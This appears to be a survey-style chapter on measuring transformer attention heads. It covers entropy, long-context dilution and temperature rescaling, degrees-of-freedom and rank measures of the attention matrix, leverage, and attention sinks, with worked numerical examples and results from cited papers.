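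Liu and colleagues measured the entropy of Pythia's attention heads on about 200,000 tokens in contexts of 2,048. They call a head low-temperature if its mean entropy falls below a threshold derived from random scores. For a row with $n$ keys, they draw Gaussian scores with standard deviation $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, about 3.9 for 2,047 keys, and calculate the entropy of the resulting weights. The threshold is the average of these entropies over all row lengths. In Pythia-12B, many heads in the later layers were below it, some with entropies close to zero. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M had the same general pattern, although some early heads were also narrow.

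The pattern doesn't hold in OLMo-2-13B, an open model from another developer, where the narrowest heads were in early layers and the later heads were at most slightly below the threshold. Liu and colleagues suggest that architecture or learning rate may be the cause. For instance, OLMo-2 normalises queries and keys before comparing them, which limits how large the scores can become. A rule such as "early layers average, late layers select" therefore needs checking for each model.

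A mean over queries also hides how a head's spread varies from one query to the next. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, plotted entropy against query position in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They call a head rigid if its entropy never exceeds $10^{-5}$ nats, which for an ordinary row of weights means one key holds all but about a millionth of the weight. In the heads they call dynamic, entropy rises and falls along the text. A head in Llama could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another, so a label from a calibration set may not hold on other inputs.

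That comparison across inputs used a condensed attention matrix to save computation. Xu and colleagues divided the text into segments, took the largest and smallest value of each coordinate of the queries and keys in each segment, and computed attention between the resulting vectors. These vectors need not match any actual token, so an entropy of $10^{-5}$ in the condensed matrix doesn't show that the rows of the head's full attention matrix are that narrow.

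The condensed measurements can still help reduce computation. Xu and colleagues set a fixed limit on the number of keys for rigid heads and adjusted the limit for dynamic heads when their entropy changed from one segment to the next. Combined with a method for discarding stored keys and values, this made the models up to 2.39 times faster on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. The average score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, fell from 48.94 to 48.55 for Llama and from 48.82 to 47.68 for Qwen.

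### Dilution in long contexts

A head's spread can change simply because the text gets longer. Suppose one key scores 5 higher than every other key, and the others are all equal. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of keys and $e^5$ is about 148. With 150 keys, it gets half the weight. With 10,000 keys it gets 0.015, although no score has changed. The effective number rises from 4 to about 3,200.

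This effect is called attention dilution or fading. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most a fixed $R$, no weight can exceed $e^R/(e^R + n - 1)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. A head can avoid dilution only if its best key's lead over the other keys grows or if most of the added keys score much lower than the existing competitors.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, using language models with 345 million parameters trained on 8,000-token (8K) contexts. They compared the entropy for the same query tokens as the context grew. With full attention, the mean absolute change from 8K was 0.71 nats at 16K, 1.66 at 32K and 2.64 at 64K.

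These changes are larger than repeating the keys would cause. Duplicating every key in a row raises its entropy by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and having eight copies of each key instead of one raises it by 2.08. If most of the measured changes were increases, attention at 64K was flatter than it would have been with eight copies of the original keys. This suggests that the scores became less selective beyond the training length, in addition to the dilution from having more keys.

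### Rescaling the scores

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the context length. In the example above, a key's score must exceed the others by about $\ln n$ for the key to keep half the weight. That is 5 for 150 keys and 9.2 for 10,000, so multiplying all the scores by 1.84 would restore the weight of 0.5. Alibaba's Qwen language models use a factor proportional to $\ln n$ for contexts longer than their training length. Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) instead multiplies the scores by $s \ln n$ and learns a separate $s$ for each head.

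Other methods imply different growth rates. Hayase and Karakida (2026) compare factors proportional to $(\ln n)^{\xi}$ in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. Analyses that assume Gaussian scores lead to $\xi = \tfrac12$, Qwen and SSMax use 1, and YaRN, a popular method for extending the context of RoPE models, corresponds to 2. When the context grows from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, these three exponents would multiply the scores by about 1.11, 1.23 and 1.51.

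Hayase and Karakida argue that the right rate depends on how many keys score close to the top one. Let $N(t)$ be the number of keys within $t$ of the top score, including the top key itself. They define

$$\Lambda = \sup_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

and prove that this is the critical scale for the multiplier as the context grows. If the multiplier is much smaller than $\Lambda$, the difference between the top two weights vanishes. If it is much larger, nearly all the weight goes to one key.

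In the example with a lead of 5 over 9,999 equal keys, $N(t)$ jumps from 1 to 10,000 at $t = 5$, so $\Lambda = 9.21/5 = 1.84$, the same factor as before. If only 100 keys score 5 below the top key and the other 9,899 score 20 below it, $\Lambda$ is 0.92, and the top key keeps a weight of 0.60 without rescaling. Two heads that attend over the same 10,000 tokens may therefore need different corrections, or none.

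Their experiments support the view that no single exponent is right. On two collections of long texts, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best beyond its training length with an exponent of 2 to 2.5. In a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch with a learned multiplier for each of 1,024 positions, an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5 fit best. The experiments measure different things, because the first selects one rule for a finished model and the second lets the model adapt to its multipliers during training.

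All these rules except SSMax apply the same correction to every head, which Wang and colleagues consider a mistake. They prove, for simplified cases, that a head that retrieves one token needs an effective number that stays low as the context grows, while a head that summarises the whole text needs one that increases. A multiplier strong enough for the first would stop the second from covering the text. Their method, AdaRoPE, gives each head $h$ its own multiplier at context length $L$:

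$$\lambda^{(h)}(L) = \frac{1}{\mathcal{T}^{(h)}} \left[\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\max(L, L_{\text{ref}})}{L_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right]^{\gamma^{(h)}}$$

The model learns $\mathcal{T}^{(h)}$, the head's general temperature, and $\gamma^{(h)}$, which controls how quickly the head sharpens with length. $L_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference length, usually the model's original context length when the aim is to extend the context. The multiplier is constant below $L_{\text{ref}}$, which protects performance on short texts, and constant at every length if $\gamma^{(h)}$ is zero.

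In models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch, the average $\gamma$ was highest in the first layer and settled at about 0.1 in later ones. At that value, scores in a context eight times the reference length are only about 12% larger than at the reference length. AdaRoPE extended the context of an existing Llama model better than YaRN did, but it also learns separate rotation frequencies for each head, so the improvement doesn't come from the multipliers alone.

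Temperature can also depend on factors other than length. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a transformer for tabular data, contrasts SSMax with an earlier method in which small neural networks set a temperature for each query. *SharpDraft* (2026) separates the number of keys from the contrast between the top $k$ scores and the rest, and derives a scaling rule that keeps the combined weight of the top $k$ keys at a reference level. The aim is to help a small model draft long texts for a larger model to check.

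### Why there is no cross-validated bandwidth

Statisticians have good methods for choosing a bandwidth, but these methods all depend on the observed responses. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes each observation in turn, predicts its response from the others, and selects the bandwidth with the smallest total squared error. Plug-in rules estimate the noise variance and the curvature of the unknown function, then use both in a formula for the bandwidth that minimizes expected error.

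A head has no observed responses, and token $i$'s own value vector is a poor substitute for them. A head that perfectly copies the previous token's value could still have a large cross-validation error, because neighbouring tokens usually differ. Cross-validation would then select a bandwidth that makes each token's neighbours resemble it, which is unrelated to what the head contributes.

The closest workable substitute is the whole model's loss, which Hayase and Karakida used to compare predictions when they varied the exponent in Qwen. The same test could be run on a single head by multiplying its scores by several factors and measuring the model's loss for each. The factor with the lowest loss would suit the rest of the network, whose later layers have adapted to the head's existing output, so it would not estimate the right amount of smoothing for the head's own data. Training already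 adjusts the scale of the scores to reduce the loss, and theorists have proved that, for certain regression tasks, trained attention adapts the width of its window to the task.

### Equal spread, different reading

Spread is a good measure of whether a head attends to one token, a phrase or a large part of the context. However, shuffling the weights in a row doesn't change any of the three measures. If the running example had weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 instead of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its effective number would still be 1.85, but its output would be 7.9 rather than 2.5.

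A model can keep its attention entropy fairly stable and still retrieve poorly. Hu and colleagues compared two sparse architectures, NSA and HiLS, that divide the context into blocks and select a fixed number of them for each query. At 32K, entropy stayed fairly stable in both, with mean changes of 0.22 nats for NSA and 0.15 for HiLS. But on a test that hides one fact in a long text, NSA was right 25% of the time and HiLS 100%. Full attention was right 75% of the time, although its entropy changed more than seven times as much as NSA's. Beyond the training length, NSA ranked a block containing the required evidence first much less often, while HiLS's ranking changed little.

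Entropy did matter, since scaling the full-attention model's scores with the logarithm of the context length halved its entropy change and partly restored its retrieval. But narrow attention helps only if it is on the right tokens.

You can't tell what information a head moves from the spread of its weights alone. A head that averages over 300 tokens with nearly identical values writes almost the same output as a head that reads only one of them. An effective number of tokens near 1 may mean that the head is copying a specific word, or that it is attending to an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but passes on little content.

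Heads with similar spread can also differ greatly in importance. A head in which each token attends to its neighbour (a diagonal line in a plot of the attention matrix) and a head in which every token attends to the same word (a vertical line) can both have an effective number of 1. *How Far Does BERT Look At* reports that removing all the diagonal heads from BERT-large made the model stop working, whereas removing all the vertical heads lowered its accuracy by less than 1.5%.

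## Effective degrees of freedom: how varied a head's outputs can be

If you fit a straight line to 1,000 observations, the fitted values can vary in only two independent ways, through the intercept and the slope. Effective degrees of freedom extend this count to smoothers, which have no coefficients to count. For an attention head, a similar count would show whether the outputs differ across tokens or are nearly the same. You can't tell this from the spread of the weights. If every token attends only to the first token, each row of weights is as narrow as possible, but the outputs are identical.

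### Three formulas for one count

Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, start from a definition that goes back to the statistician Bradley Efron. Suppose the responses are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

A flexible fit follows the noise in each response, so each fitted value covaries more strongly with its own response than it would in a rigid fit. If the fit is the mean of all $n$ responses, each covariance is $\sigma^2/n$ and the effective degrees of freedom equal 1. If the fit reproduces every response exactly, the effective degrees of freedom equal $n$.

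In a linear smoother, $\hat y_i = \sum_j S_{ij} y_j$. Since different responses are uncorrelated, only the term with $j = i$ contributes to the covariance, which is therefore $S_{ii}\sigma^2$. Adding these up and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the sum of the diagonal entries, or trace:

$$\mathrm{df} = \sum_i S_{ii} = \mathrm{tr}(S)$$

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, set out two alternatives. The first uses the total variance of the fitted values, $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(SS^\top)$. In a linear regression with $p$ coefficients, this total is $p\sigma^2$, so $\mathrm{tr}(SS^\top)$ takes the place of $p$. The second uses the residuals, $(I - S)y$. Noise contributes $\sigma^2\,[n - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(S) + \mathrm{tr}(SS^\top)]$ to their expected sum of squares. In linear regression, this contribution is $\sigma^2(n - p)$, so $\mathrm{tr}(2S - SS^\top)$ takes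 the place of $p$.

All three formulas agree for linear regression because its smoother matrix $S$ is a projection. It is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $SS^\top = SS = S$ and $2S - SS^\top = S$. The trace of a projection is the number of dimensions it projects onto, which is $p$ here.

Smoothing a second time flattens the curve further, so a kernel smoother isn't a projection, and different formulas for its degrees of freedom give different values. For the smoother matrix in the opening example, with three observations, $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ is 1.63, $\mathrm{tr}(SS^\top)$ is 1.37 and $\mathrm{tr}(2S - SS^\top)$ is 1.89. All three fall between 1, the value for a flat line, and 3, the value for a curve through every point.

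Statisticians use effective degrees of freedom to compare very different methods. In *Additive Models with Trend Filtering*, Sadhanala and Tibshirani (2017) simulated 3,000 observations of a sum of three functions, some much rougher than others. At its best setting, a standard spline method used about 85 degrees of freedom. Trend filtering used about 42 and had a lower error. When restricted to about 42, the splines oversmoothed the roughest function and still undersmoothed the smoothest.

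### Three heads on four tokens

The formulas apply to a head with its attention matrix $A$ in place of $S$. Here are three idealised causal heads on four tokens. In the first matrix, each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. In the second, each token attends only to itself. In the third, each token attends only to the previous one, except the first token, which attends to itself because nothing precedes it.

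$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Head | $\mathrm{tr}(A)$ | $\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top)$ | $\mathrm{tr}(2A - AA^\top)$ |
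|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Reads itself | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reads the previous token | 1 | 4 | −2 |

The three formulas agree for the uniform head even though its matrix isn't a projection. Row $i$ has $i$ weights of $1/i$, so its squared weights add up to $1/i$, which is also its diagonal entry. Agreement between the formulas therefore doesn't prove that a head acts like a linear regression.

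The previous-token head outputs $v_1, v_1, v_2, v_3$, so it passes on three different values, but none of the formulas gives 3. The −2 comes from the residuals. If the values were pure noise, three of the residuals would be differences between neighbouring values, each with variance $2\sigma^2$. These variances add up to $6\sigma^2$, more than the $4\sigma^2$ in the original data, so the formula returns $4 - 6 = -2$.

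The trace fails to measure how varied a head's outputs can be because it counts only each token's attention to itself. This makes sense in regression, where $S_{ii}$ measures how closely the fit at a point follows the response observed there. But a head mainly carries information between tokens, since a token's own information is already in its residual stream. A head that only does this has almost nothing on its diagonal. In Memory Mosaics, which exclude the diagonal, the trace is zero whatever the model has learned.

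The problem gets worse as the text gets longer. At 1,024 tokens, the uniform head has a trace of $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{1024}$, or about 7.5, while the previous-token head still has a trace of 1. By this measure, the uniform head is over seven times as flexible, even though it only averages values and the previous-token head copies 1,023 separate values unchanged.

The trace and the covariance definition also differ when the smoother matrix depends on the responses. Wang, Zhao and Fan call the difference a "search cost". It is large for a regression tree, which uses the responses to decide which observations to average. A head's trace likewise leaves out how its weights change with the input.

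### A sum over queries

Of the three formulas, $\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top)$ has the clearest meaning for a head. It is the sum of all the squared weights, and the squared weights in row $i$ add up to one over the effective number of keys $N_i$, so

$$\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top) = \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}^2 = \sum_i \frac{1}{N_i}$$

The effective degrees of freedom are the bandwidth measure summed over queries. Narrow rows each contribute close to 1 and broad rows close to 0. Row $i$ of a causal head has only $i$ keys available, so the total for 1,024 tokens lies between about 7.5, when every row averages uniformly, and 1,024, when every query puts all its weight on a single key.

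Curth and colleagues also prefer this version, because the other two depend on how much each response affects its own prediction, and a new input has no response in the data. The sum of squared weights can be computed at any input, so they average it over the inputs they want to study and multiply by the number of training observations $n$. Dividing $n$ by the result gives what they call the effective number of nearest neighbours, which is exactly $k$ for a method that averages the $k$ nearest observations.

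In their experiments on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a linear regression with more features than training images reproduced every training label. Its count on the training images, which is based on self-prediction, therefore stayed at 10,000 as they added features. On unseen images, both the count and the test error fell. Attention is closer to the unseen case, since a head's query isn't one of its keys and attention doesn't automatically favor a token's own value.

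The ratio $n/\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top)$ is the harmonic mean of the effective number of keys per row, so narrow rows dominate it. For the earlier head whose queries read either one key or 1,000, the harmonic mean is about 2, while the ordinary mean is about 500. An auditor who reports $\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top)$ should mention this weighting, because it can make a head with both narrow and broad rows look almost uniformly narrow.

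The three traces also don't distinguish copying from repetition. Consider a fourth head, in which every token attends to the first token. On four tokens, its traces are 1, 4 and −2, the same as for the previous-token head. But the previous-token head passes on three different values, while this one gives every token the same value. Separating them requires knowing whether the rows of $A$ point in different directions, which none of the traces measures.

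### Stable rank and effective rank

In any one coordinate of the value vectors, each of the $n$ tokens has a single number. The attention matrix turns this list of $n$ numbers into a list of $n$ outputs. Any such matrix has $n$ perpendicular input patterns that it maps to perpendicular output patterns, scaling each by a factor called a singular value, with $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n \ge 0$. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank, which is the number of independent ways the outputs can vary.

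Rank is too strict to be much use on real data, because it counts a pattern that the head shrinks a millionfold the same as one that it passes on in full. Two softer counts avoid this:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2} \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big), \quad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

The sum of squared singular values equals $\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top)$, so stable rank is the previous measure divided by the square of the largest singular value. Effective rank is the exponential of entropy, computed from singular values instead of attention weights. If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, both ranks equal $m$.

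| Head on four tokens | Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads itself | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Reads the previous token | 1.41, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2.96 |
| Uniform average | 1.27, 0.58, 0.31, 0.18 | 1.29 | 3.14 |
| Reads the first token | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both measures now separate the head that attends to the previous token from the one that attends to the first. They differ on the uniform head, whose later rows are all similar averages. Its stable rank is close to 1, the value for a single pattern, but its effective rank is higher than the previous-token head's because its three weaker patterns still count.

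Stable rank can fall by half when just two tokens attend to the same token. In the previous-token head, two tokens attend to the first token, which raises the largest singular value from 1 to $\sqrt2$. At 1,024 tokens, this gives a stable rank of 512, while the effective rank is about 1,023.

The eigenvalues of $A$ don't measure how varied a causal head's outputs can be, as Li and Yao (2026) point out in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*. The mask makes $A$ lower-triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Like their sum, the trace, they don't show how the head divides its attention among earlier tokens. On four tokens, the previous-token head has eigenvalues 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as the head that reads only the first token.

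### One strong pattern and hundreds of weak ones

Li and Yao measured both ranks in GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They analysed every head separately on each of 12 Wikipedia documents, each cut to 1,024 tokens. The median stable rank was 1.18 and the median effective rank was 314.

A head can have a stable rank close to 1 and an effective rank in the hundreds. Suppose each token in an idealised head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on itself. Every output is then mostly the same vector, with a small contribution that differs from token to token. At 1,024 tokens, the largest singular value is about 28.8, another 1,022 are 0.1, and the last is almost zero. Stable rank is 1.01 because it uses the squares of these values, and the small ones add only about 10 to a total of 840. Without squaring, the small values make up 78% of the sum, and the effective rank is about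 377.

This is an illustration, not a measurement of any GPT-2 head, and a head near the median on one measure may not be near it on the other. But the median stable rank does suggest that many queries attend to the same keys. At this length, a causal head that averages uniformly has a $\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top)$ of 7.5, the smallest possible for any causal head. Li and Yao show that the uniform head's largest singular value is at most 2, so its stable rank is at least 1.87. A causal head with a stable rank of 1.18 must have a largest singular value of at least 2.5, as happens when many queries attend heavily to the same few keys.

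Stable rank is misleading when the shared key is an attention sink, because the dominant pattern multiplies the first token's value, and a sink passes on little content. If that value is zero in the example above, each output is 0.1 times the token's own value. The outputs are then as varied as the values, only scaled down, but the stable rank of $A$ is still 1.01.

Effective rank can also overstate how varied a head's outputs can be. An effective rank of 314 describes how many patterns across tokens the attention weights could carry, but a GPT-2 head's value vectors have 64 coordinates, so its outputs can vary in at most 64 independent directions.

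A head can have one large singular value even without training. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, recount earlier work on heads with random weights, where one singular value stays large as the context grows and the rest shrink. With no mask and random scores of standard deviation 1, each row's effective number of keys is about $n/e$ for a context of $n$ tokens. That makes $\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top)$ about $e$, and since the largest singular value tends to 1, the stable rank settles near 2.7 as the context grows. An auditor would need to compare a trained head with an untrained one before concluding much from a low stable rank.

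Li and Yao's explanation only partly fits the measurements. They built a simplified attention matrix by placing the singular values of a head's scores along the diagonal of a new score matrix, then applying the mask and the softmax. When the singular values of the real and simplified matrices were paired in order of size, the median average gap fell from 0.30 at 64 tokens to 0.09 at 1,024. But the simplified matrices had a median stable rank of 27.5 and a median effective rank of 95. The average gap can be small even when the few largest singular values are badly wrong, and stable rank depends mostly on those values.

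The medians also don't show how much heads differ from one another. Li and Yao calculated each head's median stable rank over the documents, and in a typical layer the highest was about four times the lowest.

### Degrees of freedom for sizing linear attention

Engineers have applied a version of effective degrees of freedom to pretrained heads, though not to the attention matrix. Standard attention compares every query with every key, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by replacing the kernel $\exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt d)$ with $\Phi(q) \cdot \Phi(k)$, where $\Phi$ turns each vector into a list of $M$ features. The model can then keep running totals over the keys, so compute grows in proportion to the length. A larger $M$ allows a better approximation but requires more compute.

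Nishikawa, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention*, choose $M$ separately for each layer. They run text through the model, pool a head's queries and keys, and draw a random sample of vectors from the pool. They then compute the kernel between every pair of sampled vectors, which gives a matrix $\Sigma$ with eigenvalues $\theta_j$, and calculate

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} = \sum_j \frac{\theta_j}{\theta_j + \lambda}$$

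This is the trace formula for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. The tolerance $\lambda$ sets how much error is acceptable. An eigenvalue far above $\lambda$ counts as nearly 1, and one far below it as nearly 0. With the best choice of random features, the number needed to keep the error within this tolerance is provably proportional to the total count, apart from a logarithmic factor.

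In GPT-2, with $\lambda = 2^{-8}$, the count ranged from 1.1 for one head in the fifth layer to 173.8 for one in the second. Most heads had a count well below the highest in their layer. In the first layer, for example, eleven heads had counts between 2 and 16.2, and the twelfth had 150.

Heads in the same layer usually share one feature size, so Nishikawa and colleagues divided a fixed budget between layers using the highest count in each. With an average of 64 features per layer, the second layer got 182 and the ninth got 28. They trained the features, fine-tuned the resulting models and tested them on seven language tasks. When they trained the features to match the original attention weights, average accuracy was 41.9% with the adjusted sizes and 39.6% with 64 features in every layer, compared with 42.7% for the original GPT-2. The advantage of adjusted sizes shrank to 0.4 percentage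 points when they trained on next-token prediction, and equal sizes did about 0.1 points better when they matched the raw kernel values.

The count is useful for this purpose, but it measures how hard a kernel is to approximate over a whole collection of texts, whereas the rank of $A$ concerns the outputs on one text. The count does not depend on the mask, the division by row totals or the values.

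Like distances between queries and keys, the count also depends on the coordinates, because the pooled sample includes pairs of queries and pairs of keys, which attention never compares. Doubling every query and halving every key multiplies the dot products between queries by 4 and divides those between keys by 4, so the count changes even though the attention matrix stays the same. The count is therefore safe to compare across heads only as a guide to how hard they are to approximate in their current coordinates.

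### What happens when layers stack up

Eigenvalues become informative when the same averaging is repeated. A uniform causal head applied to the values 1, 4 and 10 outputs 1, 2.5 and 5. A second application gives 1, 1.75 and 2.83, and a third gives 1, 1.38 and 1.86. The head's eigenvalues are 1, ½ and ⅓, and the second token's distance from the first halves each time. The previous-token head makes the values equal faster, giving 1, 1 and 4 and then 1, 1 and 1. Its eigenvalues other than 1 are zero, so it destroys variety over several layers even though it preserves it well in one.

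Researchers call this convergence rank collapse. Yihe Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that in networks built only from attention layers, the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one at a doubly exponential rate, much faster than with a fixed averaging matrix. Attention weights depend on the tokens, so as the tokens become more alike, their scores do too. Hayase and Karakida note that later work by Lorenzo Noci and colleagues connected the collapse to vanishing gradients for queries and keys, which would make it hard for a model to learn where to attend.

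In a real transformer, the residual stream preserves each token's own vector even if every head adds the same vector to every token. A low stable rank in one head is therefore not a sign that the model's representations have collapsed. Checking for collapse requires measuring the residual streams.

### Why one head's spectrum isn't enough

A layer's heads also write to the residual stream together. If head $h$ has attention matrix $A_h$, a matrix $V_h$ with one value vector per row, and $W_h$ as its slice of the output projection, the layer adds

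$$Y = \sum_h A_h V_h W_h$$

The singular values of $Y$ depend on how the heads' outputs overlap, which separate measurements of each $A_h$ can't capture.

Suppose two heads, P and Q, each read four tokens. In P, the second token reads itself and the others read the first token. In Q, the third token reads itself and the others read the first. Both attention matrices have singular values of 1.73, 1, 0 and 0, so they have the same stable rank and the same effective rank. But a layer with two heads that share P's attention pattern can write at most two different vectors, one to the second token and one to the rest, while a layer with P and Q can write three. If the two heads with P's pattern write exactly opposite vectors, the layer adds nothing.

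Hayase and Karakida prove a more general result for layers with random weights and perpendicular input vectors. They show that, once the part shared by all tokens is removed, the combined output has the same limiting distribution of singular values as the output of a simpler layer, in which rescaled scores plus Gaussian noise replace the softmax weights. They use this result to compare two ways of saving parameters. Sharing keys and values between heads doesn't change this distribution if the number and width of the heads stay the same, but using the same vectors as both keys and values within a head does.

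The change comes from how the values relate to the keys, so a table of the heads' attention matrices wouldn't show it. To measure how varied a layer's contribution is, an auditor should compute the singular values of $Y$ directly, since the model already produces $Y$ when it runs.

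## Leverage: how strongly one token can move a head's output

Leverage measures how far a head's outputs would move if one token's value changed, whereas the singular values of the attention matrix describe the head as a whole. In many language models, the first token has by far the most leverage, although it contributes very little to the outputs.

### Leverage in linear regression

Suppose a regression has $p$ coefficients, and let $X$ be the table of predictors, with one row per observation. Least squares gives the fitted values

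$$\hat y = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

$H$ is the smoother matrix of linear regression, which statisticians call the hat matrix because it turns $y$ into $\hat y$. Its diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the leverage of observation $i$, the amount the fitted value at that point rises when $y_i$ rises by 1. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $p$, so the average is $p/n$. Many analysts look more closely at any observation with more than twice the average leverage.

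When the fit is a straight line, an observation's leverage grows with the squared distance between its input and the mean input. For example, if five observations have inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, the last has a leverage of 0.97, so the line must pass close to it whatever its response is. The other four have leverages between 0.21 and 0.32.

If all five responses equal their inputs, the last point lies on the line through the others, and removing it does not change the fitted line. If the last point's response is 0 instead of 14, the slope drops from 1 to −0.08. The point's residual, the gap between its response and its fitted value, is only 0.43 in size, and no other residual is smaller in size. Checking only for large residuals would therefore miss the point that flattened the line.

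Cook's distance combines the residual $e_i$ with the leverage:

$$D_i = \frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_{ii}}{(1-h_{ii})^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the estimated noise variance. $D_i$ is the total squared change in the fitted values when observation $i$ is removed, divided by $p\,s^2$. Analysts often treat a $D_i$ above 1 as a warning, and the point with a response of 0 has a $D_i$ of about 47. Leverage alone wouldn't distinguish this point from the harmless one on the line, since both have a leverage of 0.97.

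### Rows and columns of the attention matrix

The diagonal of $A$ covers only each token's attention to itself, so for a head we need the whole matrix. With the attention pattern fixed, adding a vector $\delta$ to token $j$'s value moves output $i$ by $A_{ij}\,\delta$. The attention weight is therefore the leverage of token $j$ on output $i$. Adding up a column gives the token's total leverage over the text:

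$$C_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$$

Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so for a text with $n$ tokens the column sums add up to $n$ and average 1. In the three-observation smoother matrix from the opening example, the column sums are 0.90, 1.10 and 1.00, so no observation dominates. If every token attends only to the first, that token's column sum is $n$ and all the others are zero.

The causal mask raises the column sums of early tokens, because more queries can attend to them. On a four-token sequence, a head that weights all visible tokens equally has column sums of 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Dividing each sum by the number of queries that can attend to the token gives column means of 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. Early tokens still have higher means, because early rows divide their weight among fewer keys. At 1,024 tokens, the first token's column mean in this head is only 0.007, which is a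 useful baseline for the figures below.

### Leverage scores of keys

Research on faster attention uses the word "leverage" for a different quantity. Kannan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *LevAttention*, compute the diagonal of a hat matrix with the keys as predictors:

$$\ell_j = k_j^\top (K^\top K)^{-1} k_j$$

$K$ has one key per row. The score measures how unusual a key is among the other keys, and it doesn't depend on the queries or the values. The scores add up to $d$, the dimension of the keys.

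The paper's main results concern attention that replaces the exponential with a power, such as the square of the dot product. With squares, $\ell_j$ is exactly the largest weight any query can give key $j$. Since the scores add up to $d$, at most $d/\varepsilon$ keys can receive a weight of $\varepsilon$ or more across all possible queries. For 64-dimensional keys and a weight of 0.1, that is at most 640 keys, however long the text is, and an algorithm can find them without looking at the queries.

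This guarantee fails for softmax attention. If $n$ keys are spaced evenly around a circle, each has a leverage score of only $2/n$, but a long enough query pointing at any one of them gives that key nearly all the softmax weight. *Efficient Attention via Pre-Scoring* (2025) ranks keys by clustering as well as by leverage, and its evidence for softmax attention also comes from experiments.

In *LevAttention*, image models trained to use only the 32 highest-scoring keys, out of 197 or 785, kept more than 90% of the accuracy of full attention, but models trained with 32 randomly chosen keys did about as well. A high score means only that some query could single out the key. If the text contains no such query, the key's column of $A$ can still be close to zero.

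### How much attention the first token gets

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) looks for a way to run language models on endless text. When Llama-2-13B stored the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens to save memory, its perplexity on a book rose to 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the four original tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so it hardly mattered which tokens came first.

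"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" plotted the attention maps of Llama-2-7B and found that, after the first two layers, heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token. It named such tokens attention sinks. In 2019, researchers had similarly found BERT heads attending to separator tokens.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) computes the first token's column mean in every head and reports the share of heads where it exceeds 0.3. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models.

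| Model | Threshold | Share of heads above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.3 | 77.0% | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 92.5% | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99.0% | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46.0% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73.5% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78.3% | Barbero and colleagues |

The threshold probably explains most of the difference between the two 8B models. Barbero and colleagues' introduction describes the 405B result as almost 80% of the attention, but their table reports a percentage of heads. If the first token receives more than 0.8 of the attention in 78.3% of heads, its average share across all heads is more than 62.6%.

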